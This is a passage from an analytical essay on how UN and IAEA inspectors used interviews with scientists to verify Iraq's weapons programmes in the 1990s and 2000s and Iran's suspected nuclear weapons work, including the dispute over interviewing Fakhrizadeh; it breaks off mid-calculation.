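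The missing growth medium had made Iraq's denials useless, but Iraq probably dropped them when it did because it hoped to end sanctions. In late May, Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz had offered to address the biological programme if UNSCOM declared the chemical and missile files closed. Ekeus would not declare them closed, but he reported in June that Iraq had done most of what the Council required in those two fields. Aziz cited the positive parts of that report when he agreed to discuss the biological programme.

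UNSCOM had made a mistake in April by publishing its calculation of how much medium was missing, which told the Iraqis what total they had to reach. When inspectors read a draft of the new declaration in July, they strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its production and consumption figures to account for the missing tonnes. Showing interviewees the evidence may force an admission, but it also tells them what a false story has to explain. Psychologists have studied this problem in experiments.

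### What Kamel's defection added

Iraqi officials had to guess what Kamel would tell the inspectors. On 14 August Hussam Amin, who headed the Iraqi office that dealt with the inspectors, wrote an internal memo listing matters that Iraq had not declared. Iraq invited Ekeus back to Baghdad and claimed that Kamel had ordered technical staff to hide information without other leaders' knowledge. On 17 August it disowned the biological declaration it had submitted 13 days earlier and said it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

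On 20 August Ekeus complained publicly that he still had not received any documents. An Iraqi general then suggested that he stop at a farm on his way to the airfield, and said it had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, Ekeus and his team found boxes containing well over half a million pages, mostly about the nuclear programme. UNSCOM doubted that the collection was complete, since the boxes held few production records and nothing from the defence ministry's archives.

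Ekeus met Kamel in Jordan a few days later. Kamel told him that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons and that he had given the order to destroy the chemical ones. This claim became public only shortly before the 2003 invasion. It was largely right, as far as later investigators could tell, but UNSCOM had good reasons not to rely on it. Kamel had run the programmes while Iraq was deceiving inspectors about them. Iraq had also used claims of destruction to hide other missile work. It had declared that it destroyed 89 missiles in 1991 when it had destroyed 83, and the extra six helped to hide missile tests and its efforts to make its own engines.

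Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 and died within days. Squassoni writes that the regime had lured him back. Inspectors could no longer ask him about the documents, and his death showed scientists still in Iraq the danger of talking.

In December 1995 UNSCOM reported that the new information had confirmed what it had long believed about the biological programme and the nerve agent VX (United Nations, 1995). This is fair for the biological programme, where UNSCOM had identified the right factory a year earlier, but generous to UNSCOM in other fields. It had to abandon its accounting for missiles and chemical munitions, although Ekeus had reported good progress on both only two months before Kamel left.

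### What interviews could do without documents

The VX investigation helps show what interviews contributed, because UNMOVIC lists what each source of evidence added. Purchasing data showed that Iraq had bought large quantities of the ingredients, and former suppliers helped corroborate this. Searches found some records, defectors described how Iraq had put VX into weapons, and laboratories found traces of its breakdown products. Interviews with scientists and technicians helped identify gaps in Iraq's declarations.

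Inspectors still needed other evidence to fill those gaps. In March 1995 Iraq declared that it had made VX only on a laboratory scale, between April 1987 and September 1988. UNSCOM concluded from the farm documents that the work ran from May 1985 to December 1990 and reached industrial scale. Iraqi officials then admitted making 65 tonnes of an ingredient used only for VX, enough for about 90 tonnes of the agent. In 1996 Iraq declared that it had produced 3.9 tonnes of VX, according to the United Nations' *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005).

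In the first four years, interviews did not correct UNSCOM's view of Iraq's programmes. UNSCOM acknowledged in its final assessment, included in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it until August 1995, and that most of its earlier favourable conclusions had rested on accepting Iraq's declarations at face value.

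Inspectors needed interviews as well as documents. Iraqi scientists described biological studies that did not appear in any of the papers UNSCOM had obtained, and their descriptions of other studies differed significantly from the papers. Inspectors also needed someone to explain abbreviations, unsigned drafts and private notes. UNMOVIC thought inspectors were unlikely to uncover a concealed programme from documents alone, because a government can easily destroy, withhold or forge them.

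Interviews therefore worked well for exposing weak points in a story, which inspectors could then check elsewhere, and for helping inspectors interpret records they already had. The evidence from Iraq gives little reason to expect more from interviews when the host state is determined to lie. But that evidence comes from poorly prepared interviews under a brutal government, so a better-trained team might do somewhat better.

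### Minders and prepared answers

Squassoni lists the presence of Iraqi minders at interviews among the main shortcomings of the inspections. Blix, who ran the IAEA until 1997, later said that most interviews had gone rather well but that Iraqi representatives had clearly intimidated quite a number of interviewees. The Iraq Inquiry quotes him in *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*. His remark suggests that inspectors could recognise obvious fear, but they had no comparable way to recognise someone who had rehearsed and stayed calm.

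Inspectors noticed prepared stories mainly from patterns across many answers. According to the United Nations report of October 1995, the errors in Iraq's draft biological declaration all seemed to hide that Iraq had filled weapons and that the military was involved. People who had honestly forgotten details would make mistakes that didn't all hide the same facts. Iraq's admissions about missiles showed a similar pattern. Before August 1995, officials mostly confirmed only what UNSCOM could already show.

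A third sign was vagueness about events that somebody should have remembered. Iraq said its leaders had given the order to destroy its biological weapons orally, in May or June 1991, but no Iraqi representative seemed able to recall the date. Officials showed inspectors a place where they said they had destroyed the warheads, then changed their account and were no longer certain of the location. This looked like lying, though people who had destroyed weapons hastily and secretly might also have had poor records and confused memories.

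Iraq blamed Kamel for ordering technical staff to keep quiet, which amounted to admitting that inspectors had spent four years questioning people who were under instructions. Such instructions fit what inspectors had observed. There is little reason to believe Iraq's claim that Aziz and other leaders knew nothing, since it was convenient for them.

### Why the files stayed open

After 1995 UNSCOM wanted documents or physical remains to support every important statement. Iraq often could not supply them because it had secretly destroyed many weapons and records in 1991. UNMOVIC notes that parts of Iraq's later declarations were based on memory, best guesses or working backwards from other figures. Inspectors distrusted such answers because Iraq had lied just as confidently before.

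Some of their suspicions were well founded. Iraq said it had lost, just after the war, 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and argued that the agent would have decayed long ago anyway. Inspectors later recovered a dozen mustard shells at a former storage site, and tests in April 1998 showed the contents were still 94% to 97% pure. In July 1998, inspectors found a document implying that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and did not return it.

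In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either prove that Iraq still had banned items or declare that it had disarmed. UNSCOM refused, reasoning that Iraq controlled access to the most important information and so had to provide the proof. This was a sound rule for verification, but it left Iraq with no way to complete the process, because Iraq could not prove that it had nothing left.

By 2007, UNMOVIC thought that much of the material in Iraq's declarations after 1995 was accurate. One of the few exceptions was the place where Iraq had destroyed some of its biological agent, which Iraqi scientists admitted only in 2004. After Iraq's earlier lies, inspectors could no longer tell that its officials were mostly telling the truth.

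### Saddam's guards and American intelligence

Iraqi staff told UNSCOM in 1995 that in the summer of 1991 site directors had packed their important documents and handed them to the special security organisations, without written orders or receipts. To trace the documents, inspectors therefore had to investigate these organisations. But the organisations also protected Saddam and watched for coups, so the answer to a question about who had driven a lorry full of documents could also reveal how his guards worked.

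It is therefore plausible that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s out of the fear that Harack and colleagues describe, that foreign powers would use knowledge of the security apparatus against Saddam. Another common explanation is that he wanted Iran and other enemies to suspect that he still had banned weapons. Both motives may have played a part, but a bluff about weapons does not by itself explain why the worst disputes concerned his palaces and guards. A leader afraid of assassination would object to inspections of these even if he had no weapons left.

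He had some grounds for suspicion. UNSCOM borrowed nearly all its staff from governments and used an American U-2 spy plane. In the summer of 1996 Iraq broke up a CIA-backed coup plot, around the time inspectors were demanding entry to security sites. Iraqi agents intercepted UNSCOM's calls and faxes, and by early 1998 they knew that UNSCOM was also working with Israeli intelligence. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence on Iraq through UNSCOM. The inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes whose targets included Saddam's security forces.

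For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, and in October 1997 it had demanded the withdrawal of UNSCOM's American staff. Access broke down partly because of the intelligence work, but also because Iraq resented the continuing sanctions and took advantage of divisions on the Security Council. The intelligence work gave Iraq a justified complaint when it refused, for almost four years, to let inspectors return. It also made interviews more dangerous for honest scientists, because their government could now treat an ordinary answer to a UN inspector as help for an enemy air force.

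The Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which employed most of its staff directly and trained them before sending them to Iraq. UNMOVIC accepted intelligence from governments but gave none in return. It concedes that this rule may have discouraged some governments from sharing what they knew, so it may have had fewer leads for checking interviewees' answers.

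## Private interviews and interviews abroad in Iraq, 2002 to 2004

The UN inspectors who returned to Iraq in November 2002 had explicit rights to interview people in private and abroad, which UNSCOM had lacked. Both rights were meant to address a problem that Blix (2003) described in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*: answers from scientists and officials had always been hard to trust, because the speakers might have in mind what "the brutal regime wanted them to say". UNMOVIC held about a dozen private interviews in Baghdad before the war, and none abroad.

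### The powers in Resolution 1441

Paragraph 5 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441 (2002)* required Iraq to give UNMOVIC and the IAEA immediate and private access to everyone they wished to interview. The inspectors could choose the form and place of each interview, inside or outside Iraq. They could help interviewees and their family members leave the country, and they alone could decide whether Iraqi observers attended. Paragraph 10 asked other governments to suggest people to interview.

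The resolution placed these duties on the Iraqi government and did not oblige individual scientists to talk. A scientist could therefore insist on having an official beside him, and the government could claim that it had not obstructed anything. This suited Iraq, because any failure to cooperate would count as a further "material breach" and strengthen the American case for war.

The resolution also made binding an October letter to Iraq from Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, about practical arrangements. Under the letter, Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate would supply escorts to help inspectors communicate with the people they wanted to interview. Inspectors who wanted to see a scientist alone might therefore have to contact him through the office that supplied the witnesses.

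### Refusals and tape recorders

The IAEA held the first formal interview in late December, at Baghdad Technical University. According to UN News' *UN resumes interviews of scientists on Iraqi arms programme*, the inspectors picked a private office at random and used no cameras or recorders, but the scientist asked for an Iraqi witness to join him. Gulf News reported around the same time that the IAEA had begun interviewing Iraqis without a minder. This seems to have been wrong or premature, because according to a British government brief of 16 January, only two formal interviews had taken place by then, and both interviewees had asked for Iraqi officials to be present.

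The second interviewee was a metallurgist who had played no part in Iraq's old nuclear programme. The next day the inspectors' spokesman had to clarify, in a statement published by the IAEA, that his earlier remarks about the interview did not mean Iraq had a secret nuclear programme. This gave anyone due to be questioned later another reason to want a witness, because they had seen that a public comment on an interview could cause trouble for the person interviewed.

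On 20 January Iraq promised to encourage people to accept private interviews. A few days later, according to UN News' *Iraqi personnel decline UN request for private interviews*, an IAEA team flew to a former nuclear site to question a man alone. Representatives of the Monitoring Directorate travelled with the team. The man declined to be alone with the inspectors, and one of the representatives sat in. On 27 January Blix told the Security Council that UNMOVIC had asked 11 people for interviews and that all would speak only at the Directorate or with an official present, according to Scoop's *Security Council Briefed By Chief Un Weapons Experts On First 60 Days*.

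The first acceptances came in early February. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) records that just before Blix and ElBaradei arrived for talks on 8 February, Iraq told the inspectors that three people who had refused were now willing. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* reports that in this period UNMOVIC questioned a senior scientist for about four hours and a missile expert for two and a half, and the IAEA questioned a chemical engineer for two and a half hours, all without Iraqi witnesses. Blix found UNMOVIC's three interviews informative, but by 14 February nobody else had accepted his terms.

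On 7 March Blix told the Council that UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for private interviews and that 10 had accepted, seven of them in the previous week. On 11 March a statement published by the IAEA reported nine private interviews since 28 February and five that had failed because the interviewee set a condition. The last row of the table adds these figures to the February totals, assuming that all 14 requests came from UNMOVIC and went to people it had not asked before.

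| Date in 2003 | People UNMOVIC had asked | Private interviews held |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 16 | 0 |
| 28 February | 28 | 3 |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 |
| 11 March | about 42 | about 12 |

Only 3 of the first 28 people agreed to a private interview, but about 9 of the next 14 did. The government was probably deciding who could go in alone. Iraq announced the first three changes of mind itself, and acceptances rose when the chief inspectors were about to visit or report to the Council. Some people may still have decided for themselves that a private interview was less dangerous than a war. Blix also thought that Iraqi officials seemed to have encouraged people to stop asking for minders and tape recorders. This got him more interviews, but a government with that much influence over scientists could also have told them what to say.

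Some scientists who agreed to be interviewed without a witness insisted on recording the interview. In the case reported on 11 March, UNMOVIC called off the interview because a chemical researcher wanted to tape it. A recording would have let the security services check every word. But a scientist with nothing to hide might also have wanted one, because he had no other way to prove to those services that he had said nothing disloyal during several hours alone with foreign inspectors. UNMOVIC probably lost some interviews with honest people because of its rule against taping.

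### What Britain expected from interviews

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the prime minister, had high hopes for the interviews. In a brief of 16 January, which the Iraq Inquiry summarises, its chairman, John Scarlett, noted that UNSCOM had found interviews extremely important, above all for the biological programme, where it had little other information. Interviews done well could "uncover gaps in Iraq's cover story", and he thought Iraq was worried about this. Britain had given the inspectors a database of about 6,000 names and advice on interview technique, and was preparing a shortlist of priority candidates. But it knew little about who had worked on weapons since 1991, and doubted that UNMOVIC and the IAEA had the skill to question people effectively. On 17 January Tony Blair, the prime minister, urged Blix to hold interviews without minders.

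Scarlett's approach had a good precedent, since questions about growth medium had helped expose Iraq's false account of its biological weapons program in 1995. But he assumed that Iraq still had a cover story. If interviewers found nothing because Iraq no longer had weapons, London could still blame Iraqi coaching or the inspectors' lack of skill, both of which the brief had already described. The brief did not say what answers would count as evidence that Iraq was telling the truth.

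### Why nobody went abroad

The United States wanted interviews outside Iraq to start quickly. In December Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, said inspectors should give them high priority, according to Dawn. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Wants Iraqi Scientists Questioned* reports that Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, led a team planning how to speed up the search for people who knew about the weapons. The CIA had debriefed most earlier defectors. To avoid the appearance of another CIA operation, the administration urged the UN to recruit arms specialists from around the world as interviewers.

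Blix accepted that interviews abroad might be necessary, but he had doubted since November whether he could take people out if their government objected. He also refused to pressure the scientists, and any who declined the invitation would stay in Iraq. TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* quotes him as saying that UNMOVIC was "not going to abduct anybody" and was not "a defection agency".

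According to TIME, UNMOVIC planned in January to start inviting scientists to Cyprus within days. Cyprus had agreed to host the interviews but would not grant asylum. Britain and the United States had offered to take people in, so a scientist who was afraid to go home would have had to settle in one of the two countries preparing to invade Iraq. ElBaradei said he would interview Iraqis abroad only if he was assured that they could get asylum or return home safely (IAEA, 2002). The IAEA was also considering how to get their families' consent and how to protect people after they left.

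No outside government could promise a scientist a safe return to Iraq. Asylum might protect the scientist, but not the relatives who stayed behind. StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2002) pointed out that an Iraqi's family included parents, aunts, uncles and cousins, any of whom the regime might punish. ABC News quoted an unnamed defector who said officials had threatened to go after the remaining relatives even if a scientist took his close family with him. His account is hard to check, but UNMOVIC had to plan for it being true.

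Moving whole families would have been a large operation. Suppose a scientist has a wife, four children, two living parents, and three siblings who each have a spouse and four children. That makes 26 people, without counting aunts, uncles, cousins or other in-laws. For all 38 people on Blix's list, it would have meant moving almost 1,000 people, which would have been impossible to keep secret.

Iraq never formally refused to allow interviews abroad, and its promise of 20 January to encourage interviews covered them too. But American-led investigators later found that the regime had not let scientists from its old nuclear programme leave their jobs or the country, so few of them could have taken the promise as permission to go.

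UNMOVIC was still working out the practical arrangements at the end of February. On 7 March Blix said he would request interviews abroad "shortly", and the inspectors left Iraq 11 days later.

### What Iraqis said after the invasion

In May 2003 the United States set up the Iraq Survey Group to find out what had happened to Iraq's weapons. It had about 1,600 American, British and Australian members, including support staff. David Kay, who had led the IAEA's search for documents in 1991, directed the investigation at first. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, replaced him in January 2004.

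According to Duelfer's *Finding the Truth*, former UNSCOM inspectors at a Pentagon conference in September 2002 recommended an investigation that relied on help from Iraqis. War planners instead sent a military unit from one suspected site to the next, and it found no stocks of weapons. The Survey Group also began with sites, but it interviewed hundreds of Iraqis and came to depend on comparing what it learned from sites, documents and people.

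Coalition forces held the most senior people at Camp Cropper, near Baghdad airport. They had chosen most of these detainees from a prewar blacklist, based on intelligence that proved unreliable on other points too. Several of the detainees were technical managers who were not fond of Saddam, and they supplied much of the detail in the final report. Other weapons specialists stayed free and came in for questioning when asked. Most cooperated until American officials said publicly that technicians might face trial. After that they avoided the group, and the growing insurgency gave them another reason to stay away.

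The interrogators were usually military professionals who knew little about weapons programmes. One exception was the head of the missile team, a British former UN inspector who had worked on Iraqi missiles for years and could quickly tell when an engineer was being evasive. Saddam, whom American forces captured in December 2003, spoke to a single FBI agent for several hours a day over several months. The agent had learned the details of the weapons investigation, so he could recognise a revealing remark in a conversation about something else.

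The group published its main report, usually called the Duelfer report, on 30 September 2004. Its key findings, which begin with *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), support most of what Iraq had said about its weapons since the late 1990s. Saddam ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and the group found no concerted effort to restart it. The group judged that Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons that year and found no credible sign that Iraq had made more. Iraq appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and it abandoned the programme in the mid-1990s. But Saddam wanted to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended.

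The group treated interviews as critical evidence about Saddam's intentions, because he left no written plan to revive the programmes. Analysts gave some detainees written homework, and several sent long replies. They also checked answers against captured documents. When they showed Taha Yasin Ramadan, the former vice-president, a paper about his role in allocating oil contracts, he gave them details of the corruption involved.

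But the detainees had new reasons to lie. Many feared prosecution and would not incriminate themselves. They blamed people who were dead or had fled, or repeated things the interrogators already knew. Ali Hassan al-Majid, known as Chemical Ali, talked at length but denied any part in the chemical attacks on the Kurds. Sabir al-Duri, a former general, by contrast implicated himself when he described assassinations abroad and the torture of political prisoners.

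In a note to the Iraq Survey Group's addendums of March 2005, Duelfer judged it very unlikely that a mobile biological weapons capability remained undiscovered. He thought that with so much access to the people involved, the group would probably have got a concrete sign of it from somebody. Such silence had been very weak evidence in Baghdad before the war. It was stronger by 2005 because nobody had to fear Saddam's police any longer, and a detainee with a real secret might have hoped to trade it for better treatment. People were certainly willing to sell such information, and the group received many reports of hidden weapons, but most turned out to be scams or mistakes.

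By then the coalition had held some detainees for almost two years. Salon's *Botched investigation* (2005) reports that the addendums criticised "inexperienced and uninformed" interrogators and found that the coalition had often detained the wrong people. An estimated 105 scientists and officials were still in custody, although Duelfer said the weapons inquiry had finished with them. He noted that many detainees had been very cooperative and some were overdue for release.

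### True denials and coerced ones

On 24 December 2002 Hussam Amin said that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and that the inspectors knew it, according to PBS NewsHour's *Iraqi Official Says "Nothing to Add" to Arms Declaration* (2002). In August 1995 Amin had written the memo listing what Iraq was still hiding from UNSCOM. His 2002 denial was broadly true, but inspectors could not have known that from the denial alone.

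A short calculation shows why conditions in Iraq mattered so much. Suppose an inspector is 80% sure that a secret programme exists and questions scientists who would know about it. If there is no programme, they all deny it. If there is one, a share *d* of them deny it anyway. After *n* denials, the inspector should put the chance of a programme at

0.8 × dⁿ ÷ (0.8 × dⁿ + 0.2).

In Baghdad, where the security services could reach their families, perhaps 95% of scientists would deny a real programme. Five denials would then lower the inspector's estimate of the probability that a programme existed only from 80% to about 76%. If safety abroad reduced the share of scientists who would deny a real programme to 50%, five denials would lower the estimate from 80% to 11%.

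The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the scientists decide independently what to say and that the inspector has picked people who would know. Most of Iraq's nuclear scientists, for example, could probably have denied the crash programme of 1990 honestly. But the calculation supports the American view that interviews abroad could have provided much better evidence than interviews in Baghdad if the scientists had felt safe. Many would not have felt safe with dozens of relatives still in Iraq, so *d* might have stayed close to 95%.

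Experience after the war suggests that safety alone would not have been enough to get scientists to tell the truth. Staff from the biological programme waited until several months after the regime fell to admit that they had misled the UN about destroying their bulk agent. A few days in Cyprus might not have been long enough to get the same admission. Inspectors who noticed contradictions without learning the reason for them could have taken them as a sign that Iraq still had the agent.

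Individuals could also have hidden things without their government's knowledge. The Survey Group found two cases in which scientists who had worked on uranium enrichment kept documents and technology, apparently on their own initiative, because they expected the work to resume. If one of them had revealed this in an interview abroad in February 2003, the US government would probably have treated it as proof of an active programme.

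Asylum would also have given interviewees a motive to exaggerate. Someone who hoped to settle in the United States with his family might have thought a story about hidden weapons would help his case more than a denial. The informant Curveball had already given a false account of mobile germ-weapon laboratories from outside Iraq, so being abroad did not ensure that people told the truth.

Interviews abroad would therefore probably not have convinced governments that already believed Iraq had weapons. They might have helped with narrower questions, such as how much Iraq had destroyed in 1991. Iraq had named 83 people who it said helped destroy its chemical weapons that year. Inspectors could have questioned a dozen of them separately, compared the dates, places and quantities each person gave, and then dug at the sites they described. Inspectors were already examining bombs that Iraq had unearthed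 at one destruction site. Blix told the Council on 7 March that the work needed to resolve the main disarmament questions, including interviews, would take months even if Iraq cooperated actively.

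## Iran's refusal to let inspectors question its nuclear scientists

The IAEA spent more than a decade asking Iran about suspected work on nuclear weapons, but it never got to question Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the man it believed had managed that work. The agency had far more time than the inspectors in Iraq, but for years it had no clear right to interview him.

The annex to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2011) details the agency's suspicions that Iran ran a secret programme called the AMAD Plan until late 2003. Its engineers allegedly developed fast detonators, tested a type of explosive charge that could compress a bomb's core, and studied how to fit a new payload into the Shahab 3 missile. Diplomats called these suspicions the "possible military dimensions" of Iran's nuclear programme. One government supplied much of the evidence, in over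 a thousand pages of reports, letters and drawings. More than ten governments added other information, including records of suspects' foreign travel.

According to these governments, Fakhrizadeh was the plan's executive officer, and he later led the organisations that resumed parts of the work. He would have been a valuable witness because he could probably have explained how the separate projects were connected. In May 2008 the agency still could not show Iran a link between the project to obtain uranium and the one to redesign the missile's payload. An engineer on either project could have described his own work honestly without knowing about the other.

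### What right the agency had to interview anyone

Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, lets the agency inspect nuclear material. From December 2003 to February 2006, Iran also voluntarily applied the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Neither agreement gives inspectors the right to summon a named person for questioning.

The agency did not claim such a right. In February 2006 the IAEA acknowledged that it had limited legal authority to investigate possible weapons work that did not involve nuclear material. It asked Iran for more openness than the two agreements required, including access to "relevant individuals". The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006) records that the agency's Board of Governors had made a similar request on 4 February.

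The UN Security Council then gave these requests legal force, most clearly in Resolution 1929 of June 2010. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) summarises the resolution as requiring Iran to give the agency access without delay to all the "sites, equipment, persons and documents" it requested. The Council described this as an existing obligation, although the agency had said in 2006 that access to individuals went beyond the safeguards agreements. Unlike the 2002 resolution on Iraq, Resolution 1929 did not provide for private interviews or interviews abroad.

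Wilner writes in *Khamenei* that the United States wanted the 2015 nuclear deal to include interviews with scientists. The final text gave inspectors a procedure for gaining access to suspicious sites, with up to 24 days to settle a dispute, but no equivalent procedure for interviewing people. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, required Iran to cooperate fully as the IAEA requested, but left out the reference to persons in Resolution 1929. Resolution 1929 lapsed when the deal took effect in January 2016. Britain, France and Germany triggered its return in September 2025, but Iran, Russia and China deny that this had any legal effect.

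### The professor whom inspectors met

The agency did get one interview it wanted. The Physics Research Centre, set up to advise Iran's Ministry of Defence, had tried to buy equipment that could be used to enrich uranium. The agency had been asking about the centre since 2004, and asked to question the people involved, including its former head. On 26 January 2006 Iran declined to make him available, saying that the equipment was for a technical university where he had also been a professor.

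The agency repeated its request, and inspectors met the professor in Iran on 26 February, the day before the agency issued its next report. Iraq had also produced witnesses shortly before the inspectors reported to the Security Council. The professor supported Iran's explanation. He said that he had used his contacts and his office at the centre to order equipment for the university, but that he did not know what research the other professors were doing.

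Inspectors could check the professor's claim against samples they had already taken from some of the equipment at the university. In June the IAEA (2006) reported that these samples contained a few particles of natural and highly enriched uranium. Iran replied that nobody had bought or used the equipment for nuclear work and that it was investigating how the particles got there. By February 2008 the agency no longer considered the contamination an outstanding issue, so the particles did not prove that the professor had lied.

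In the agency's account of the interview, the professor says that university departments had used certain electrical and laser equipment. But Iran had said in January that its attempts to buy this equipment had failed, and the agency's April report mentions only attempts to buy it. The professor may have contradicted his government, or somebody may have misunderstood him or summarised him badly. Without a transcript, outsiders can't tell which.

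He was probably Seyed Abbas Shahmoradi. The Institute for Science and International Security (2011), an American research group, identifies Shahmoradi as a head of the centre who also worked at Sharif University of Technology. Citing IAEA documents, it reports that he had signed a contract with Danilenko, the Soviet explosives specialist. If Shahmoradi was the professor, inspectors had met someone who could have told them why Iran hired Danilenko, but the published account of the meeting covers only the equipment.

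### Iran's reasons for withholding Fakhrizadeh

Iran continued to refuse an interview with another former head of the centre, who was almost certainly Fakhrizadeh. In March 2007 the Security Council froze the assets and restricted the travel of more people linked to Iran's nuclear activities, including Fakhrizadeh, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Iran, Adds Arms Embargo* (2007). His entry noted that Iran had refused to let the IAEA interview him. These penalties were poorly suited to securing an interview, because the decision to withhold him was presumably his government's and restricting his travel made a meeting outside Iran less likely.

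Iran mainly responded that the evidence was false. In May 2008 it submitted a 117-page reply that confirmed some of the names of people and organisations in the documents but called the documents "forged". Iran argued that anyone could have altered electronic files. The IAEA thought the material was too extensive and complex for forgery to be likely. The forgery claim was also a weak reason to refuse an interview with Fakhrizadeh, since he was well placed to explain what he had really been doing in 2002.

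Iran also argued in 2006 that some of the agency's questions fell outside its safeguards agreement. For interviews, this was a reasonable reading of the agreement until the Security Council intervened.

In May 2015 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, ruled out interviews altogether. "This is interrogation", he said, according to DW's *No talking to Iranian atomic scientists* (2015). In the fuller version quoted by the Belfer Center, he also objects to foreigners "encroaching upon their privacy" and extends the ban to scientists in other sensitive fields. President Hassan Rouhani backed him.

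Safety was a more serious reason. Assassins had killed several Iranian nuclear scientists since 2010, and Iranian officials accused the IAEA of leaking names. The risk was a strong argument for protecting an unknown engineer but a weaker one for protecting Fakhrizadeh, whom the Security Council had already named publicly. An interview could still have revealed who worked for him and where. He was also a senior defence official, so Iran had ordinary military secrets to protect even if he no longer did any nuclear work.

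### How the agency reached its assessment without him

In August 2015 Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, said Iran had refused for five years to let the agency interview Fakhrizadeh. He believed the agency could complete its investigation anyway, and told The Wall Street Journal that "someone who has a different name" could answer its questions (The Washington Times, 2015).

Under a road map agreed that July, Iran sent written explanations on 15 August and the agency replied with questions on 8 September. The two sides then held technical meetings in Iran over about a month, and inspectors visited several sites. The published road map does not mention interviews, but two separate arrangements stayed confidential and may have included more about whom the agency could meet. The assessment does not name the Iranians who answered the agency's questions.

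The agency could test some of Iran's answers without interviewing Fakhrizadeh. Iran said it had developed its fast detonators to prevent accidents with explosives, and in 2014 it listed five such accidents. The agency found that the accidents did not fit the timing of the detonator programme and had nothing to do with it. Iran later listed six more, at least one of which did not appear to involve a detonator. Iran also said it had always used a suspicious building at the Parchin military complex to store chemicals for making explosives. Samples from the building contained no trace of such chemicals, and satellite images supported earlier signs that a large cylinder had stood there in 2000. But Iran had spent years altering the site, and the agency said this had seriously undermined its work.

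Iran also declined to discuss some computer modelling of explosions because the work had conventional military uses. For other calculations, it showed inspectors a named researcher's doctoral thesis. The agency noticed that Iranian publications on the subject shared some wording and measurements with the secret studies that other governments had described.

In December the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

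Amano defended the assessment as "factual, technically sound and balanced" in a statement published by the IAEA. According to EA WorldView, the US State Department stressed that Iran had met its commitment to provide responses, and wanted the issue closed so that governments could focus on carrying out the deal. Abbas Araghchi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, claimed that the report confirmed Iran's full cooperation, according to USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*. The agency had said only that Iran kept to the agreed schedule, and it rejected several of Iran's answers.

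Critics in Congress had expected a weak investigation. After Amano briefed senators in August, Bob Corker, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, said most of them left with greater concerns about the inspections than they came with. They objected especially to the confidential arrangements.

The agency's choice was defensible, because it had enough other evidence to reject Iran's denial of a coordinated programme. But it learned nothing new about preparations for a nuclear test or the warhead's firing system, and all it could confirm about fitting the warhead to a missile was that two workshops existed. Fakhrizadeh might have helped on these subjects. The choice also set a bad precedent, because Iran won relief from sanctions without letting inspectors interview him.

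### The stolen archive

In January 2018 Israeli agents took a large collection of nuclear files from a warehouse in Tehran. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented some of them that April, and Iran called them fake. The files described the AMAD Plan as a project to build five warheads, a much more specific aim than any in the agency's 2015 assessment. They also identified Fakhrizadeh as its leader and described how, after the 2003 halt, he and his colleagues planned to divide the remaining work between open and secret activities.

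An interviewer would have wanted to ask Fakhrizadeh about these plans, but he would probably have denied them, since Iran was still denying in 2015 that the AMAD Plan was a weapons programme. The lack of documents therefore probably mattered more than the lack of an interview. Inspectors later found uranium particles at sites Iran had not declared, and in May 2025 the agency concluded that three such sites had been part of a structured secret programme until the early 2000s. By then inspectors could no longer ask Fakhrizadeh about it, because he had been assassinated in November 2020.

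### Access since the strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and scientists in June 2025, and the United States also carried out strikes. By January 2026 the IAEA had inspected all 13 declared facilities that the attacks had not hit, but none of the three main sites that were bombed, according to Reuters' *Iran* (2026). Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the IAEA must first clarify its position on the attacks, and called for a special protocol for visits to bombed sites.

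The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. A later confidential IAEA report, seen by AFP, called the lack of access a "proliferation concern" and said inspections had to take place without delay. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, replied that nobody could bomb protected facilities and then use the consequences as grounds for complaint against Iran, according to *Tehran rejects use of IAEA report as ‘tool of political pressure’* in the state-run Iran Daily. This public dispute is about sites and has hardly touched on interviews with scientists. Iran now has even more reason to keep its scientists' names and movements secret.

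### What a refusal proves, and what it could cost

Iran may have refused to let inspectors question Fakhrizadeh because it was still running a weapons programme, because it did not want to admit to an old one, or because it feared for his life. The second explanation best fits the agency's 2015 findings. Inspectors could not have learned this from the refusal alone, or known from it what he would have said.

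A refusal is stronger evidence if an honest state has little reason to refuse. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 50% chance that a state is hiding a project, and that 90% of states with such a project would withhold its manager. If 60% of honest states would also withhold the person the verifier asks for, because they fear spies or assassins, a refusal raises the chance of a hidden project to

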